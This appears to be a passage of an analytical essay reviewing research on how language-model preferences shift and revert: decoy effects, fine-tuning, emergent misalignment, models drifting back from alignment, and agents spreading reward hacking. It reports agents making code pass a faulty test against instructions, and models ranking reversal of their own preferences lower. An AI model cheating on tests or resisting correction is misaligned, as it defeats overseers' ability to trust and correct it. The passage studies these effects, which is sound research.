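Reversal also works differently in AI systems. A person's coffee habit fades if they stop drinking coffee, but a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Sending Elster's labourer back to the farm therefore corresponds to retraining the model on the earlier kind of examples. Developers can also load a saved copy of the old weights, which nobody could do for the labourer. Because loading the copy restores the old state exactly, it is more informative to measure how much retraining it takes to restore the old behaviour without it.

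### Changing only the list of options

Few experiments on models' preferences change only the list of options. The clearest is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Nobody who likes returns and dislikes risk would choose it, so the odds of picking the first portfolio over the second should have stayed the same.

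Trained preferences didn't last in any of the models. Buchanan and Foster give each model a score of 2/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the factor by which the odds change in either direction, so a perfectly stable model scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponding to a change in the odds of about 17 per cent, to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, corresponding to a 15-fold change.

Even a 15-fold change in the odds often leaves the ranking intact. A model that favours one portfolio by 100 to 1 will still favour it by about 7 to 1 after such a change, but a preference of only 3 to 1 can reverse. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't.

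The change in preference can last only while the third portfolio is on the list. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a separate session, so when the third portfolio is removed, the model has the same weights and receives the same text as before it was added. For the seven models whose internal scores they could read directly, the original odds would return exactly.

This sensitivity may come from how a model processes text and have little to do with preferences. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories, with almost 300,000 queries. The main tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer was asking about, had correct answers. Adding an unrelated category that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability typically changed the odds between the correct answer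 and its closest rival by 22 to 26 per cent, after allowing for random variation. With 255 categories, the typical change was almost threefold. A second model, which scored each category separately, barely changed.

None of these added options resembles the grapes, which the fox wanted to eat. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tests a slightly closer case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, and sometimes also saw a "phantom decoy", an appealing candidate who wasn't available. The phantom influenced which of the others they picked, though less consistently than an inferior but available candidate did. This doesn't show whether being unavailable made the phantom candidate less appealing to the models.

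To test for sour grapes, a researcher could tell a model that its favourite outcome had become impossible and ask it to rank all the outcomes again. If the favourite dropped, the researcher could say that it was possible after all and ask for another ranking. The favourite might return to its old place in the same conversation, or only in a new one.

### Training a preference in

Fine-tuning can change measured preferences quite precisely. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and trained Llama-3.1-8B to match its votes on 10,196 questions. On 2,550 other questions, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Buchanan and Foster trained the same model to have one of two attitudes to risk, and its later choices closely matched whichever attitude it was trained to have. Neither result shows that the trained preference would survive further training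 on something else.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rank the reversal of a strong preference lower. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A model's opinion of retraining may have little effect on the outcome.

### Emergent misalignment and the way back

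Training on a narrow task can also change a model in ways its developers didn't intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the gain on the task.

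Several studies have found that further training can restore a model's earlier behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on correct code realigned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The retraining also weakened the internal features most responsible for the misalignment, which suggests that it changed more than the model's choice of words.

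Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested reversal most directly in *An Emergent Mirage*. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer, to train copies of Qwen2.5-14B in three phases. One copy learned the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Another learned the safe answers, then the risky ones, then the safe ones again. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions, collected 50 answers to each, and had another model judge how many were misaligned.

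In the first results, training on risky answers quickly misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples realigned it. A second round of risky answers then had little effect on the copy that had started with them. This looked like hysteresis, and like Elster's case of learning, because the same risky examples no longer produced the same behaviour.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky answers could misalign the realigned model again. The figure of 40 examples is therefore weak evidence of how easily values change. The corrected result is closer to habituation, in which the preference changes with each move. However, they studied only one model in detail.

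The misalignment can also be counteracted without retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty while it wrote reduced this to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. On a separate honesty test, the adjusted model did better than the original. But the weights are still those of the misaligned model and the adjustment works only while it is switched on, so this doesn't really return the model to its old state.

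### Drifting back towards pre-training

In those experiments, the old behaviour was something the developers had trained in. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, asked whether a model also tends to return to its behaviour from before fine-tuning. They call this tendency "elasticity" and compare it to a stretched spring.

Their theoretical argument depends on the relative sizes of the training sets. Suppose a model is trained on a large pre-training set, then on an alignment set one thousandth of that size, and then a little on something else. Under their assumptions, its fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data, so most of what it loses is what it learned from the alignment data.

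Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones and vice versa. They did this with three models and three datasets, which gave 27 comparisons. In all of them, the model's prediction error during training was lower when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers. Some of the differences were large (0.159 against 0.202) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The reason may be that a later copy has already passed through the earlier stage.

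A second experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples started out better but got worse faster at first, then more slowly. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

In the second experiment, the negative examples pushed the models back, so it doesn't show that models drift back by themselves. Training on neutral material would be a better test, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning also weakened safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some training examples cause much more of this reversion than others. Ji and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights, so it is uncertain how strong the effect is in today's leading systems.

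### Changes that end with the conversation

Experience can also change a model's answers while its weights stay the same. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him. Its opinion shifted to match the essay, and the shift depended on whether it had been told it could choose which side to argue. People show a similar pattern in experiments on cognitive dissonance. But the essay was still in the context when GPT-4o gave its opinion, and the experiment would not affect what it said in a new conversation.

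Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether a change of this kind carries over to new tasks. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 AI agents, language models that could read and write files, run tests and submit code. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Each agent also had instructions not to write code aimed at passing particular tests and to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

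Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Some agents continued in the same conversation. In another experiment, a new agent took over and saw only the first agent's notes. The table shows how many cheated on the second problem.

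| Who solved the second problem | First record showed an accepted cheat | First record was empty |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A new agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The habit therefore carried over to a new task, but mostly within one conversation. With 168 agents in each group, the remaining gap of 7 percentage points between the new agents could easily be due to chance. The 38-point gap does not show that the change survived a return to the old circumstances, because the first problem and its accepted cheat were still in the agent's context. Clearing the context came closer to restoring those circumstances, and most of the change disappeared.

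### Changed preferences or changed beliefs

The agents may have wanted the same thing all along, such as to have their work accepted, and learned from the record that cheating would achieve it. In that case only a derived preference changed. Vaid's experiments give this explanation considerable support. When agents who worked alone were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, though they had seen nobody cheat. Among team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, adding a line to the record to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

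Even so, 68 per cent cheated after reading that the acceptance no longer stood. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A belief that cheating was approved can't easily explain this. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, because it contains code that passes a test they could not pass honestly. In Elster's terms, this would add to the options the agents believed they had. An agent that had been willing to cheat but hadn't known how could then start cheating without a change in its preferences.

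Neither explanation requires a change in the agents' underlying preferences, though the experiments don't rule one out. Learning that the system accepts cheating isn't enough by itself to make a model cheat. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. Perhaps its training had given more weight to following the rule than to passing the test, so learning that the system accepted cheating gave it no reason to cheat.

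To separate beliefs from preferences more cleanly, a researcher could tell both groups before the second problem that a person would read the code, reject any cheating and ignore the automatic check. If agents that had seen the cheat accepted still cheated more often than the others, a belief about what the system accepts would be an unlikely cause. They might still cheat more because they knew better how to do it, so the researcher would also have to show both groups the method.

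All of Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the cheating could not have become a lasting trait of the model. It could become one if developers later trained a model on records that included accepted cheats, but Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misalignment. To find out, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on such records and another on honest ones, retrain both on honest work, and compare them in new conversations. They would also have to keep the honest and dishonest examples similar in length, or they could repeat the mistake that Rao and colleagues found in their first results.
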